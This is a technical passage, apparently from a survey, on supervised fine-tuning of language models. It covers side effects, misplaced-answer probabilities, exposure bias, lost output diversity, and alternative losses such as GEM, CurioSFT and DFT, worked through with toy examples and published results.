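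In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) looked for side effects in a small model, Gemma 3 1B, by comparing its internal activations before and after fine-tuning it separately on each of four tasks. The activations barely changed direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. Chopra then used sparse autoencoders to express the activations as combinations of more interpretable features. After training on a logical inference dataset, the similarity between the feature patterns in a late layer was only 0.557. Some of the features that changed had no apparent connection to the task. The autoencoders came from the original model and may describe the fine-tuned one less well, which could inflate the difference. Chopra measured features, not responses, but the result is a reason to include prompts unrelated to the training task when checking a fine-tuned model.

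### Answers that belong to another question

The last row of the table is the most worrying. Suppose one training example asks how to remove cigarette smoke from a room and another asks about upcoming video games. During SFT, the answer about video games became steadily more probable as a reply to questions like the one about smoke.

A good answer from the test set is just as irrelevant to the prompt as an answer to another training question, but the model never trained on it, and its log-probability eventually fell. Training on the other answer, under its own question, seems to matter. Ren and Sutherland also ran the probes on prompts the model had never trained on. By their rough comparison, the difference between trained and untrained prompts was largest for the demonstrations, smaller for answers to other questions, and smaller still for rephrasings. This is the order one would expect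 if direct training on a response has the strongest effect.

The two toy prompts reproduce the pattern. The model trains on 8 for the even prompt and 3 for the odd one, and half of every logit change on either prompt carries over to the other. After one step on both, the probability of 3 on the odd prompt rises from 0.50 to 0.64, and the probability of 8 on that prompt also rises, from 0.10 to 0.118. Training on 3 pushes 8 down, but the carry-over from the even prompt pushes it up more. The probability of 8 peaks at 0.128 after the second step and then falls, because the model can tell the prompts apart well enough to fit both. In Ren and Sutherland's runs, the corresponding curves were still rising when training stopped.

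Ren and Sutherland hypothesize that this effect contributes to one kind of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. Ren limits the hypothesis to a category from work by Ravichander and colleagues, which covers facts that were wrong in the pretraining data or that the model took out of context. Ren's example is a model that imports a function called `fscore` from the Python library scikit-learn. The library has no such function, but forum posts about the F1 score could easily have used the name.

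The experiments support the first half of the hypothesis, that SFT makes misplaced answers more likely. They give weaker support to the claim that this leads to hallucination. On Anthropic-HH, the average log-probabilities of these answers lie between roughly −190 and −140. At −140, the chance of sampling the whole answer is around $10^{-61}$. Short answers can be far more likely than the average, but a model will practically never produce a typical misplaced answer in full. The hypothesis therefore has to be about fragments of these answers, and a log-probability for the whole response doesn't show whether the model has become more likely to begin a misplaced answer.

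Teacher forcing scores the misplaced answer about video games by feeding the model the answer's own words, one after another. If the model has trained on that passage, by the fifth word it may predict the rest easily, whatever the question was. The total score would then rise even if the model had become no more likely to start talking about games. Recording the scores of the first few tokens separately would show whether it had. Sampling answers and counting the ones that contain facts from other training answers would be a more direct test.

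Ren attributes the `fscore` error in the example to the pretraining data. The same mechanism could operate in pretraining and fine-tuning, but the experiment covers only fine-tuning, since its probes follow answers that the model saw in that phase. Ren also suggests that more explicit prompts might help, and expects the effect to be stronger when two questions are about similar topics. The reported curves average all the probe prompts without sorting them by topic.

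Ren and Sutherland cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, which found that training a model on new facts tends to make it hallucinate more. The model might be borrowing from other answers, but it might instead have learned to answer confidently about things it doesn't know. The finding is therefore only weak support for the borrowing hypothesis, and the two explanations suggest different remedies.

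### Running the check during fine-tuning

Ren and Sutherland's design needs little more than a loop that scores fixed text, and a developer can use a smaller version of it to monitor an ordinary training run. Their 500 prompts are a reasonable size to start from. It is worth taking half of the prompts from the training set and half from held-out data, since memorised demonstrations behave differently from new ones. For each prompt, the useful responses to prepare are:

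- the demonstration, or a reference answer if the prompt is held out
- a correct answer in different words, and if possible a correct answer that takes a different approach
- a plausible bad answer containing the specific fault the developer wants to avoid, such as an invented citation
- the demonstration for another training question, and a good answer to a question outside the training set
- the base model's own answer from before training
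- the demonstration with its words in random order.

The good and bad answers should come from the same writer or model and have similar lengths. Ren and Sutherland found that training on ChatGPT's rephrasing of a dataset response raised the probability of other ChatGPT responses more than that of the dataset response, largely regardless of what those other responses meant. If ChatGPT writes the bad answers and people write the good ones, a difference between the curves may reflect only style.

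The developer scores every probe before training and then periodically during it, more often at the start because the early rise can be brief. Besides the total log-probability, the developer should record the log-probability of the first few tokens, the entropy of the model's predictions, and the average log-probability per token, which keeps long responses from dominating. At some of these points, the model should also write its own answers to the held-out prompts for a person or a verifier to grade, because log-probabilities of prepared text can't reveal kinds of error that the text doesn't contain.

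#### Reading a rise in bad responses

If bad answers, good rephrasings and unrelated English all become slightly more likely over the first few hundred training examples, while scrambled text becomes less likely, the model is probably just adapting to the style of the data. Ren and Sutherland usually saw this pattern in their runs, and it is no reason to stop training.

The useful comparison is between bad answers and good answers that nobody demonstrated. Comparing bad answers with the demonstration makes training look better than it is, because SFT directly raises the demonstration's probability. In the first toy step, the log-probability of the wrong answer 7 rises by 0.04 and that of the demonstrated 8 by 0.99, so the gap between them widens. But the log-probability of 2, a right answer nobody demonstrated, falls by 0.31. If bad answers keep gaining probability relative to good answers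 nobody demonstrated, training is not teaching the distinction the developer cares about, and more epochs on the same data are unlikely to help. Demonstrating a wider range of good answers might help, as might a method that explicitly evaluates outputs.

For misplaced answers, it matters whether the first tokens have become more likely. If only the later tokens have, the model may simply have memorised the passage. If the first tokens have too, the next step is to search the sampled answers for names, numbers and phrases from other training examples.

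Making wrong answers more probable isn't always harmful. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 39,000 correct solutions to mathematics problems, then added about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers. SFT raised the probability of the wrong solutions just as it did the correct ones, yet the model's average score on general reasoning tasks improved further. Hou and colleagues suggest that the wrong solutions still contained correct intermediate steps. The additions also more than tripled the dataset, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wrong solutions. Still, the result is a good reason to distinguish, when probing, between answers that go wrong in the last line and answers that are bad throughout.

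#### Deciding when to stop

The log-probability of the training demonstrations keeps rising for as long as SFT runs, so it can't show when to stop. Grades on samples from held-out prompts should determine which version of the model to keep. The probe curves help explain changes in those grades and can give early warning of them. The clearest warning is when the log-probability of the training demonstrations keeps rising while that of the held-out reference answers has levelled off or begun to fall. If the log-probability of good rephrasings falls at the same time, this suggests that the model is fitting exact wording.

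A single evaluation can mislead because it may catch a high or low point by chance. In the runs of about ten epochs in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), the scores of models under ordinary SFT fluctuated considerably on tasks outside the training domain. The models' entropy also dropped sharply after each epoch, which the paper describes as a possible sign of overfitting. It is safer to save several versions, including some from just before and just after an epoch ends, and to test each on both the target task and unrelated ones. If the target score has levelled off, the earliest version at that level is usually the better choice, because further epochs mostly teach the model exact wording and give misplaced answers more time to gain probability.

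## Finding what a single demonstrated path leaves untried

When each prompt comes with one written response, the model isn't trained to continue from prefixes the demonstrator never reached, including those that follow the model's own mistakes. The data also shows no other routes to a right answer for that prompt, so the model may stop sampling them even if it never makes a mistake.

### Mistakes that lead to unpractised prefixes

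In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) use the term "exposure bias" for the first problem, which comes from teacher forcing. Errors may accumulate once the model writes its own prefixes.

Suppose a model reads a list of digits and, after each one, writes whether the running total is even or odd. It works from the previous answer and makes an error in 1% of steps. Under teacher forcing, the previous answer is always correct, so the model gets an average of one answer wrong in a list of 100 digits. When it generates alone, it works from its own previous answer, so an error makes every later answer wrong until a second error reverses it, and the average rises to about 29 wrong answers. For a list of ten digits, the average is 0.1 wrong answers under teacher forcing and 0.5 when the model generates alone.

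The arithmetic comes from an example by Kääriäinen, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) cite in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They also restate a general bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved for imitation learning, the field that studies how to learn behaviour from demonstrations. Let $\epsilon$ be the average chance that the model departs from the demonstrator at a prefix the demonstrator reached, and let each of $T$ steps cost between 0 and 1. The model's expected total cost $J(\hat\pi)$ then satisfies

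$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon,$$

where $J(\pi^*)$ is the demonstrator's cost. The chance that the model departs somewhere is at most $T\epsilon$, and after a departure it can lose up to 1 at each of $T$ steps. Some problems really do show this quadratic growth.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The model produces a sequence, the demonstrator writes down what they would have done at each point in it, and these corrections join the training data. The model then trains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. If the model departs from the demonstrator with probability $\epsilon$ at the points it reaches itself, its total task loss exceeds the demonstrator's by at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong step can add to the loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards.

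In the running-total task, a demonstrator who can reread the digits would write the correct answer at the next step after a mistake, so $u$ is 1. A model that learned to do this but still made a mistake 1% of the time would again average one mistake per 100 digits. But when a wrong step ruins every step after it, $u$ is of order $T$ and the bound is again quadratic in $T$.

DAgger is awkward for text because someone has to supply the right next word after any prefix the model writes. Ranzato and colleagues describe a method that avoids this by sometimes feeding the model its own words but keeping the targets from the reference text. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is still the reference's fifth word, so the model is trained to write "walk" again. A stronger language model can supply better targets. *Distill Where the Student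 Goes* (2026) studies answering questions in other languages from English evidence. In its method, a fixed teacher model supplies next-token probabilities only at prefixes the student model wrote. This is meant to address problems such as the student drifting into the wrong language early in its answer.

### Does the damage grow with length?

The quadratic bound compares responses of different lengths at the same error rate per step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that this is the wrong comparison for SFT, because its loss is the negative log-probability of the whole demonstration. With enough demonstrations, minimising this loss limits the chance of departing anywhere in the response. If that chance is 10%, the model can depart at only about 0.1% of steps in a 100-step response.

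When the whole response gets a single score between 0 and 1, a departure from the demonstrated path can lower the score by at most 1, whenever it happens. For a demonstrator who always responds the same way, Foster and colleagues prove a bound on the expected loss of score that does not depend on response length and is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. If each step is scored separately, so that the total can grow with length, the bound grows linearly with length rather than quadratically.

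The theorem assumes that the model can represent the demonstrator exactly, and it gives the strongest guarantee when all positions share parameters, as they do in a language model. Foster and colleagues also prove that, under these conditions, no online correction method, including DAgger, can improve on the bound in general.

The guarantee is weaker when the demonstrator's responses vary, as people's do. If each response gets a single score, the bound still doesn't depend on length, but halving the error takes about four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every step is scored, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length, even if the demonstrator corrects the model. In Foster and colleagues' experiments on simulated walking and an Atari game, performance was no worse on longer tasks. Performance in their simplified language experiments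 also depended little on length, though the pattern was less clear.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, drop the assumption that the model can represent the demonstrator, which can fail when a small model learns from a much stronger one. Even if training could produce a good approximation to the demonstrator, next-token prediction may select a model whose error is larger by a factor proportional to sequence length. They prove that every loss built as a sum of per-token terms has this weakness in the worst case. This includes the losses used in online imitation, so DAgger does not solve the problem in general.

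*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) proves a bound on exposure bias for a student model that learns from a teacher. The bound requires the teacher's text to cover the prefixes that the student reaches, up to a constant factor. That condition is hardest to meet where exposure bias would matter, after mistakes that the student makes often and the teacher almost never makes.

Training on a system's own predictions can also do harm. *S²LMR* (2026) compares training on correct prefixes with training on predicted ones, for a system that retrieves passages in several steps. The two versions scored within 0.04 of each other at the context length used in training, but the version trained on predicted prefixes deteriorated faster on longer contexts. The system picks passages and doesn't write text, so this result is only weak evidence that noisy prefixes can do more harm than the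 mismatch they are meant to fix.

### Taking back a mistake in writing

Swamy and colleagues raise a different objection to the DAgger argument. They doubt that learning to recover from mistakes explains the benefit of training on a model's own outputs, because a driver who drifts towards the edge of the road can steer back, but a language model can only add tokens to what it has already written, unless it has some way to backtrack.

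Models that correct themselves in writing can recover from a mistake, provided that only the end of the response counts. If a verifier reads just the final answer, "3, wait, that is odd, so 8" is as good as "8", so $u$ in the DAgger bound is small. The model cannot undo the 3 if the answer has to be a single digit, or if a reader will act on the first thing the model writes.

If a model makes errors in 1% of steps, correcting nine out of ten of those errors in writing raises the share of 100-step solutions that end with no uncorrected error from 37% to about 90%.

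*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026), a position paper, argues that SFT can't teach a model to correct errors because it treats every step before the current one as correct. This is true of polished demonstrations but less true of the long reasoning traces that developers now collect from other models, which often contain words like "wait" and a change of direction. Training on these traces gives the model practice at correcting errors, though the errors are the other model's and may differ from its own.

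Plain SFT on these traces also trains the model to make the error. If the demonstration is "3, wait, that is odd, so 8", the first target is 3, and one step of size 1 from the base model raises the probability of 3 from 0.15 to 0.36. A developer could leave the wrong tokens out of the loss and still train on the correction, but someone would have to mark each error.

Self-correction therefore resolves Swamy and colleagues' objection for tasks where only the final answer counts. It doesn't get around Foster and colleagues' result on online correction, which holds even when a mistake sets the model back only one step. They still expect correction on the model's own path to help in practice, but for reasons that current theory describes too coarsely, so the case for it has to rest on experiments.

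### Right answers the model stops sampling

The even-digit example shows the second problem most clearly. After SFT, the model assigns probability 0.96 to 8 and 0.01 to each of the other digits. Accuracy has risen from 0.80 to 0.98, but the chance that ten samples include a 2 has fallen from 99% to about 10%. This makes 2 hard to find if a later training stage or a user needs that answer.

Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, measured this effect in board games, where a program can list all the best moves in a position. They used ordinary tic-tac-toe and three variants: a 15-cell board, a board made of the corners of two joined cubes, and a 5×5 board on which players form squares. (On the 5×5 board the program searched only four moves ahead, so its "best" moves are approximate.)

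They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, on four datasets for each game. Two datasets gave a single best move per position, and the other two gave all the best moves. Within each pair, one dataset contained only the move, and the other put written reasoning before it. All four covered the same positions with the same number of training examples, so a position with three best moves appeared three times, either with the same move each time or with three different ones.

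For each game, Sha and colleagues tested a model on 100 training positions and 100 new ones, excluding positions where every legal move was best. They sampled eight moves from the model in each position. Accuracy was the share of these moves that were best, and diversity was their entropy, averaged over positions.

Training on a single best move made the models' moves more accurate, especially in familiar positions, but much less varied. Models trained on written reasoning almost always chose the same move in a given position, even though that reasoning ended by listing all the best moves.

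#### How much entropy did accuracy require?

Some loss of entropy is just the result of making fewer mistakes. Sha and colleagues therefore calculated the highest entropy possible at a given accuracy. If $k$ of $n$ legal moves are best, and the model picks a best move with probability $p$, its entropy is highest when it spreads $p$ evenly over the best moves and $1-p$ evenly over the rest:

$$H_{\max}(p) = h_2(p) + p \log_2 k + (1-p)\log_2 (n-k).$$

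Here $h_2(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. The formula uses base-2 logarithms, so the result is in bits, and the toy base model's entropy of 1.39 becomes 2.01. With three right answers out of five, the formula gives:

| Toy model | Accuracy | Entropy (bits) | Highest possible at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.80 | 2.01 | 2.19 |
| After SFT on 8 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 1.71 |

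The toy model lost 1.69 bits, but the gain in accuracy required a loss of only 0.29 bits, because a model with an accuracy of 0.98 could have kept 1.71 bits.

Sha and colleagues also found that much of the drop in entropy in the games went beyond what the models' accuracy required. The drop usually came within the first few epochs, before the models had become very accurate. Estimating entropy from eight samples per position gives somewhat low values, which makes every model look further below its ceiling than it is. The comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than the size of any one gap.

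Training on all the best moves restored part of the lost variety, and those models stayed closer to the ceiling throughout training. Without written reasoning, they were often less accurate than the models trained on one move. With reasoning, they were about as accurate in familiar positions and much more varied. In new positions, they also kept more variety and remained competitive in accuracy. The pattern held in full games against four standard opponents.

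The positions and the number of examples were the same, so this is good evidence that showing one answer causes much of the narrowing. The size of the effect may differ on other data, because the single move was always the first on the solver's list, and a model could learn the order in which the solver lists moves. People are less consistent, so a model trained on their answers to similar prompts may keep more variety.

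SFT also isn't the only cause of lower diversity. Written reasoning was associated with lower entropy in 21 of 24 comparisons, including those with the base model, and it clearly improved accuracy only in ordinary tic-tac-toe. Optimising the prompt without any training cut the number of distinct games against one opponent from 96 out of 200 to 6.

#### Raising the temperature afterwards

An obvious fix is to sample at a higher temperature. The temperature divides every logit before the softmax, so raising it makes the probabilities more even. Going from 0.3 to 0.8 raised the entropy of whole games by 0.727 for the base model, but by only 0.088 after SFT on single moves.

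The toy example suggests a further difficulty, which is that raising the temperature can't restore differences in probability that SFT has erased. The base model gave the right answer 2 a probability of 0.40 and the wrong answer 3 a probability of 0.15. After SFT, both have a probability of 0.01, and they stay equal at any temperature.

### Preserving variety during fine-tuning

Preserving the preference from the start would be better, and Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, CurioSFT, in *Learning While Staying Curious*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, and then trained it further with GRPO.

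They first tried adding a reward for entropy to the SFT loss. This raised the average entropy per token from 0.31 to 0.36, but mathematics accuracy fell from 48.5% to 48.1%, and pass@32 didn't improve. Such a reward pulls every prediction towards a uniform distribution, which in the toy example would give 7 as much probability as 2.

CurioSFT instead adds a second target through self-distillation, which means training a model on its own predictions. A slowly updated copy of the model acts as the teacher, and a temperature between 1.1 and 1.5 makes its probabilities more even. Training pulls the model towards these probabilities, while the usual SFT loss pulls it towards the demonstration.

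The teacher's probabilities rank the digits in the same order as the model's. At a temperature of 1.5, the toy base model gives the digits 2, 4, 8, 3 and 7 probabilities of about 0.33, 0.28, 0.13, 0.17 and 0.08, respectively. The two most likely digits are still 2 and 4, but the total probability of the wrong digits has risen from 0.20 to 0.26. The method therefore depends on the model's existing ranking being mostly right, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may help less when the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

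CurioSFT also chooses the temperature separately for each token. This makes the teacher's distribution noticeably more even where the model is already uncertain, often at words such as "wait" or "alternatively", and hardly changes it where the model is confident, often at names and numbers. When the temperature was fixed at 1.3 instead, average accuracy on three tests outside mathematics fell from 54.2% to 52.2%.

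| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Entropy after SFT stage | Maths accuracy after SFT stage | Maths accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO only | – | – | 47.3% |
| Plain SFT, then GRPO | 0.31 | 48.5% | 53.7% |
| CurioSFT, then GRPO | 0.43 | 51.0% | 58.7% |

CurioSFT's lead over plain SFT doubled during reinforcement learning, from 2.5 to 5.0 points. That fits the idea that reinforcement learning gains more when it starts from a model with more varied outputs. The final lead was smaller on two other base models, at 2.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. CurioSFT also made each SFT step about a quarter slower.

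The entropy "collapse" that Wang and colleagues describe in plain SFT is a decline during training, and entropy still ended at about twice the base model's 0.15. The base and fine-tuned models also write different kinds of text, and long solutions in the style of DeepSeek-R1 probably contain more points where several continuations are reasonable. Average entropy alone can't separate the effect of this change in style from that of a loss of options.

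Entropy doesn't predict the later gain very well either. GEM, a modified SFT loss in the same comparison, had the highest entropy (0.66) but reached only 56.2% after GRPO. Proximal SFT reached 56.8% with an entropy of 0.32, almost the same as plain SFT's. CurioSFT's advantage may come partly from extra entropy in useful places and partly from starting reinforcement learning with a more accurate model.

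### Paths the model would never have found

The table also shows the strongest argument for demonstrations. Plain SFT followed by GRPO beat GRPO alone by 6.4 points, despite whatever variety SFT had removed. DeepSeek-R1's solutions probably contained ways of working that the base model rarely or never sampled. (The SFT stage also added training, so the comparison doesn't isolate this cause, and Wang and colleagues cite other studies in which SFT first gave worse results than direct reinforcement learning.)

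A model that gives a correct solution a probability of one in a million needs about 700,000 samples for an even chance of producing it at least once. SFT can raise that probability from the first update. Ranzato and colleagues faced an extreme version of this sampling problem in 2015. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, a randomly initialised model had at least $10^{40}$ sequences to search, so reinforcement learning had almost no chance of finding a good one. They therefore trained on reference text first and gradually let the model continue with its own words.

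A demonstration can thus make one path reachable and others harder to reach. Which effect matters more depends on what the base model could already do, which a developer can measure.

### Testing for lost variety

The tests need held-out prompts with a reliable verifier, and the same prompt format, temperature and length limit before and after SFT. They work best before any reinforcement learning, which can also reduce variety.

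**Entropy at branching points.** A developer can sample solutions from the base model and save the prefixes where its next-token entropy is highest (the top 20%, say). The base and fine-tuned models then predict the next token at the same prefixes. Comparing each model on its own text would mix a change of style with a loss of options, which is the problem with the figures of 0.15 and 0.31. It also helps to add branching points from the demonstrations, since the fine-tuned model may no longer write like the base model. Entropy can fall simply because the model has dropped bad continuations, so the developer should also have both models complete several solutions from each prefix and check the answers.

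**Pass@k at large k.** Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, and after SFT it solves one 90% of the time and the other 1%. Average pass@1 rises from 0.30 to 0.46, but pass@32 falls from almost 1.00 to 0.64. A test with one sample per problem would show only the improvement. If pass@32 rises after SFT, the demonstrations have probably helped the model find solutions it rarely or never sampled before.

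To estimate pass@k for one problem, a developer draws $n \ge k$ responses, counts the $c$ correct ones, and calculates

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that $k$ responses picked from the $n$ include a correct one. The results are then averaged over problems. A sensible $k$ is the number of samples that the next training stage or the finished product will draw per prompt. The problems must be hard to guess, because at $k = 32$ random guessing passes nearly every question with four options.

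**Distinct correct solutions.** Pass@k can stay almost the same even when a model's correct answers become less varied. In the toy example, pass@10 is close to 1 both before and after SFT because any even digit passes, but the average number of different correct answers in ten samples falls from 2.6 to 1.2. For longer responses, a person or another model has to group the correct solutions by method, so that a change of wording doesn't count as a new solution. The count should include the same number of correct solutions from each model, because otherwise the more accurate one has more chances to show variety. Where all the correct answers are known, the entropy ceiling shows how much of the narrowing was necessary for the gain in accuracy.

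**Recovery from the model's own errors.** To isolate exposure bias, which none of these three tests does, a developer can take wrong solutions from the fine-tuned model, cut each one just after the first error, and let the model continue several times. The developer then compares these continuations with ones from correct prefixes of similar length on the same problems. If the model does well after correct prefixes but rarely recovers after its own errors, more demonstrations of flawless solutions are unlikely to help much, and training should include prefixes the model wrote itself.

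## Changing the target while keeping the demonstrations

A developer with a fixed set of demonstrations can still change what the model learns from them by replacing the one-hot target. (Other methods rewrite the demonstrations and keep the loss.)

For cross-entropy against a target distribution $Q$, the logit gradient is $p_k - Q_k$. Xie and colleagues turn this around. For any loss on a single token, they take the logit gradient $g_k$ and define the implied target as

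$$Q_k = p_k - g_k.$$

Cross-entropy against this target would move the logits exactly as the original loss does. They then split the target into two parts:

$$Q = \gamma\,\delta_y + (1-\gamma)\,\tilde\pi.$$

Here $\delta_y$ is the one-hot target, $\gamma$ is the trust placed in the demonstrated token, and $\tilde\pi$ is a distribution for the remaining probability. SFT sets $\gamma = 1$, which leaves no probability for $\tilde\pi$.

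Label smoothing sets the trust to $1-\lambda$ and spreads the remainder evenly over the vocabulary. Adding a penalty of $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the base model to the model in training sets the trust to $1/(1+\lambda)$, ignoring an overall factor that only changes the step size. The remainder then comes from the base model's prediction. CurioSFT, from the previous section, uses a softened copy of the model for the remainder. Weighting the loss by the model's own probability of the demonstrated token, $p_y$, sets the trust to $p_y$ and uses the model's current prediction for the remainder.

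For the even-digit prompt with 8 as the demonstration, the targets at the first step are:

| Method | Trust in 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Label smoothing, λ = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.920 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| KL penalty, λ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.550 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| Probability weighting | 0.10 | 0.360 | 0.270 | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.045 |

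Label smoothing stops the model from becoming certain, but it gives 3, a wrong answer, as much probability as 2, the right one. The KL penalty keeps 2 more probable than 3 because it was more probable in the base model, and the trained model would be right 90% of the time.

The first three targets stay fixed, so they are also where training ends. The last target changes during training. By the time the model gives 8 a probability of 0.19, the target for 8 has risen to 0.34, and it keeps rising towards 1. An implied target therefore describes the next step, which may be far from the final result.

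### Keeping alternatives probable with GEM

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, designed GEM to limit how much probability the alternatives lose. It computes a second distribution $q$ from the model's probabilities:

$$q_k = \frac{p_k^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\beta}}.$$

A GEM step of size 1 raises the logit of the demonstrated token by $1-q_y$ and lowers the logit of every other token $k$ by $q_k$. With $\beta = 1$, this is SFT. With $\beta = 0$, the step lowers only the logit of the most probable token, and training stops once the demonstrated token is the most probable. Between these extremes, GEM lowers the logits of likely alternatives more than SFT does and those of unlikely alternatives less.

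At $\beta = 0.7$, the value used in the GEM experiments, GEM's first step on the toy prompt lowers the logit of 2 by 0.48, compared with 0.40 for SFT, and the logit of 3 by 0.12, compared with 0.15. Lowering rare tokens less doesn't help here, because the rare alternatives are the wrong ones. GEM preserves variety mainly by shrinking its updates sooner. Suppose training has raised the probability of 8 to 0.90 and left each other digit at 0.025. SFT would still raise the logit of 8 by 0.10, but GEM would raise it by only 0.023.

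When many people answer the same prompt, GEM makes the model's probabilities more even than the frequencies of their answers. Li and colleagues prove that these probabilities end up proportional to the true frequencies raised to the power $\beta$. The same probabilities minimise a reverse KL divergence minus an entropy bonus. If people write 2, 4 and 8 with frequencies 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the model ends near 0.45, 0.31 and 0.24. If the only demonstration answers 8 and $\beta$ is above 0, unlimited training would still lead the model to always answer 8, so GEM only delays that outcome.

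The delay seems to help in practice. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses written by other models. The entropy of the model's outputs was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with SFT. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, pass@100 was 82.5% with GEM and 75.5% with SFT, while the scores for direct generation were almost the same (32.6 and 32.7). The model lost an average of 0.3 points on six general tests with GEM and 1.5 with SFT.

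### Where probability weighting comes from

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, arrive at probability weighting through the same reinforcement learning view of SFT as *Diversity or Precision?*, applied to a whole demonstrated response $y^*$:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right].$$

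The fraction acts as the reward, which is again 10 for producing 8 in the toy example. Wu and colleagues argue that this reward is badly formed, because it grows as the demonstration becomes less likely. They multiply it by $\pi(y^*\mid x)$, so that every match earns 1. The probability of a whole response is too small to be a stable weight, so they apply the correction to each token separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \text{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t.$$

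Here $p_t$ is the probability of the demonstrated token at position $t$, and sg (stop-gradient) treats the weight as a constant during differentiation. This method is called dynamic fine-tuning (DFT). Since $p\,\nabla\log p = \nabla p$, DFT performs gradient ascent on each demonstrated token's probability instead of its log-probability. This raises the token's logit in proportion to $p(1-p)$, compared with $1-p$ in SFT.

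The derivation explains the weight but is not a strong argument for it. The reward $1/\pi$ has no upper limit, but the model receives it only with probability $\pi$, so SFT's gradient on a logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude. DFT's uniform reward still requires an exact match, so 2 gets no reward.

### Learning 8 with a trust of 0.10

In the first step on the toy prompt, DFT changes each logit a tenth as much as SFT does. The logit of 8 rises by 0.09, and its probability rises from 0.100 to 0.111, compared with 0.269 under SFT. At this step size, 8 becomes the most likely answer after two SFT steps or eight DFT steps.

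The delay is far longer for a token that starts with a very low probability. If the base model had given 8 a probability of 0.001, with the rest shared among the other tokens in the same proportions as before, SFT would need five steps to make 8 the most likely token, and DFT would need about 750.

Like SFT, DFT doesn't distinguish a mistaken demonstration from one that contains something the model has yet to learn. If the demonstrator types 7 by mistake, DFT cuts the push from 0.95 to 0.048, as a developer would want. But it also cuts the push on a correct 8, because the base model gives both digits a low probability. A mistaken 3 gets a larger push, 0.128, than the correct 8 because the base model gives 3 a higher probability.

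DFT also works poorly when a prompt has several right answers. Suppose the demonstrations answer a prompt with 2, 4 and 8 at frequencies 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. SFT converges to those frequencies. DFT has the same gradient as the loss $1-p_y$, which averages 0.62 for a model that matches the frequencies but 0.50 for one that always answers 2. DFT therefore pushes the model towards the most common answer, even though the demonstrations include the others.

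### How much of the gain is sharper sampling?

Despite these problems, DFT did much better than SFT in Wu and colleagues' mathematics experiments. They trained five models on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of worked mathematics problems, and averaged accuracy over five tests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 21.3% before training, 23.6% after SFT and 37.2% after DFT. Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.0%, 6.3% and 11.0%, respectively.

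The advantage of probability weighting over SFT depends on how well the base model already predicts the training data. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measures this as the average probability the base model gives to the training tokens. On mathematics solutions, the average was 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and probability weighting beat SFT by about 14 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 0.76 and the gain was about 4 points. On medical reasoning, the average was about 0.50, and the two losses did about equally well. On puzzles where the model has to read words drawn in text characters, the average was about 0.01, and SFT did better.

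In mathematics, Li and colleagues also ran ordinary SFT but left out every token with a probability below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then scored 38.2%, compared with 36.5% with probability weighting and 22.7% with plain SFT. Most of the gain therefore comes from giving unlikely tokens little or no weight. Those tokens may have been errors, but a model might also do better without imitating someone else's unusual phrasing.

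The better method on medical data varied by model, so the "about equal" result is not settled. Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same medical dataset and got 47.4% with SFT and 38.6% with probability weighting. With Qwen2.5-7B, they got 40.4% with SFT and 47.4% with probability weighting, both below the base model's 48.5%.

Part of DFT's lead in mathematics also comes from Wu and colleagues' choice to sample answers at a temperature of 1.0. At that temperature, a model that spreads its probability widely often samples an unlikely token and makes an error. A more concentrated model avoids some of these errors even if it has learned no more mathematics. On MATH500, a standard set of problems, the Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B model they trained scored 43.8% after SFT and 64.9% after DFT.

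Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, repeated that training setup and tested the model by always picking the most likely token. SFT scored 61.6% and DFT 59.2%, so the 21-point gap disappeared. SFT also scored higher on Llama-3.1-8B (24.0% against 15.5%), but DFT was still well ahead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B (65.4% against 53.4%).

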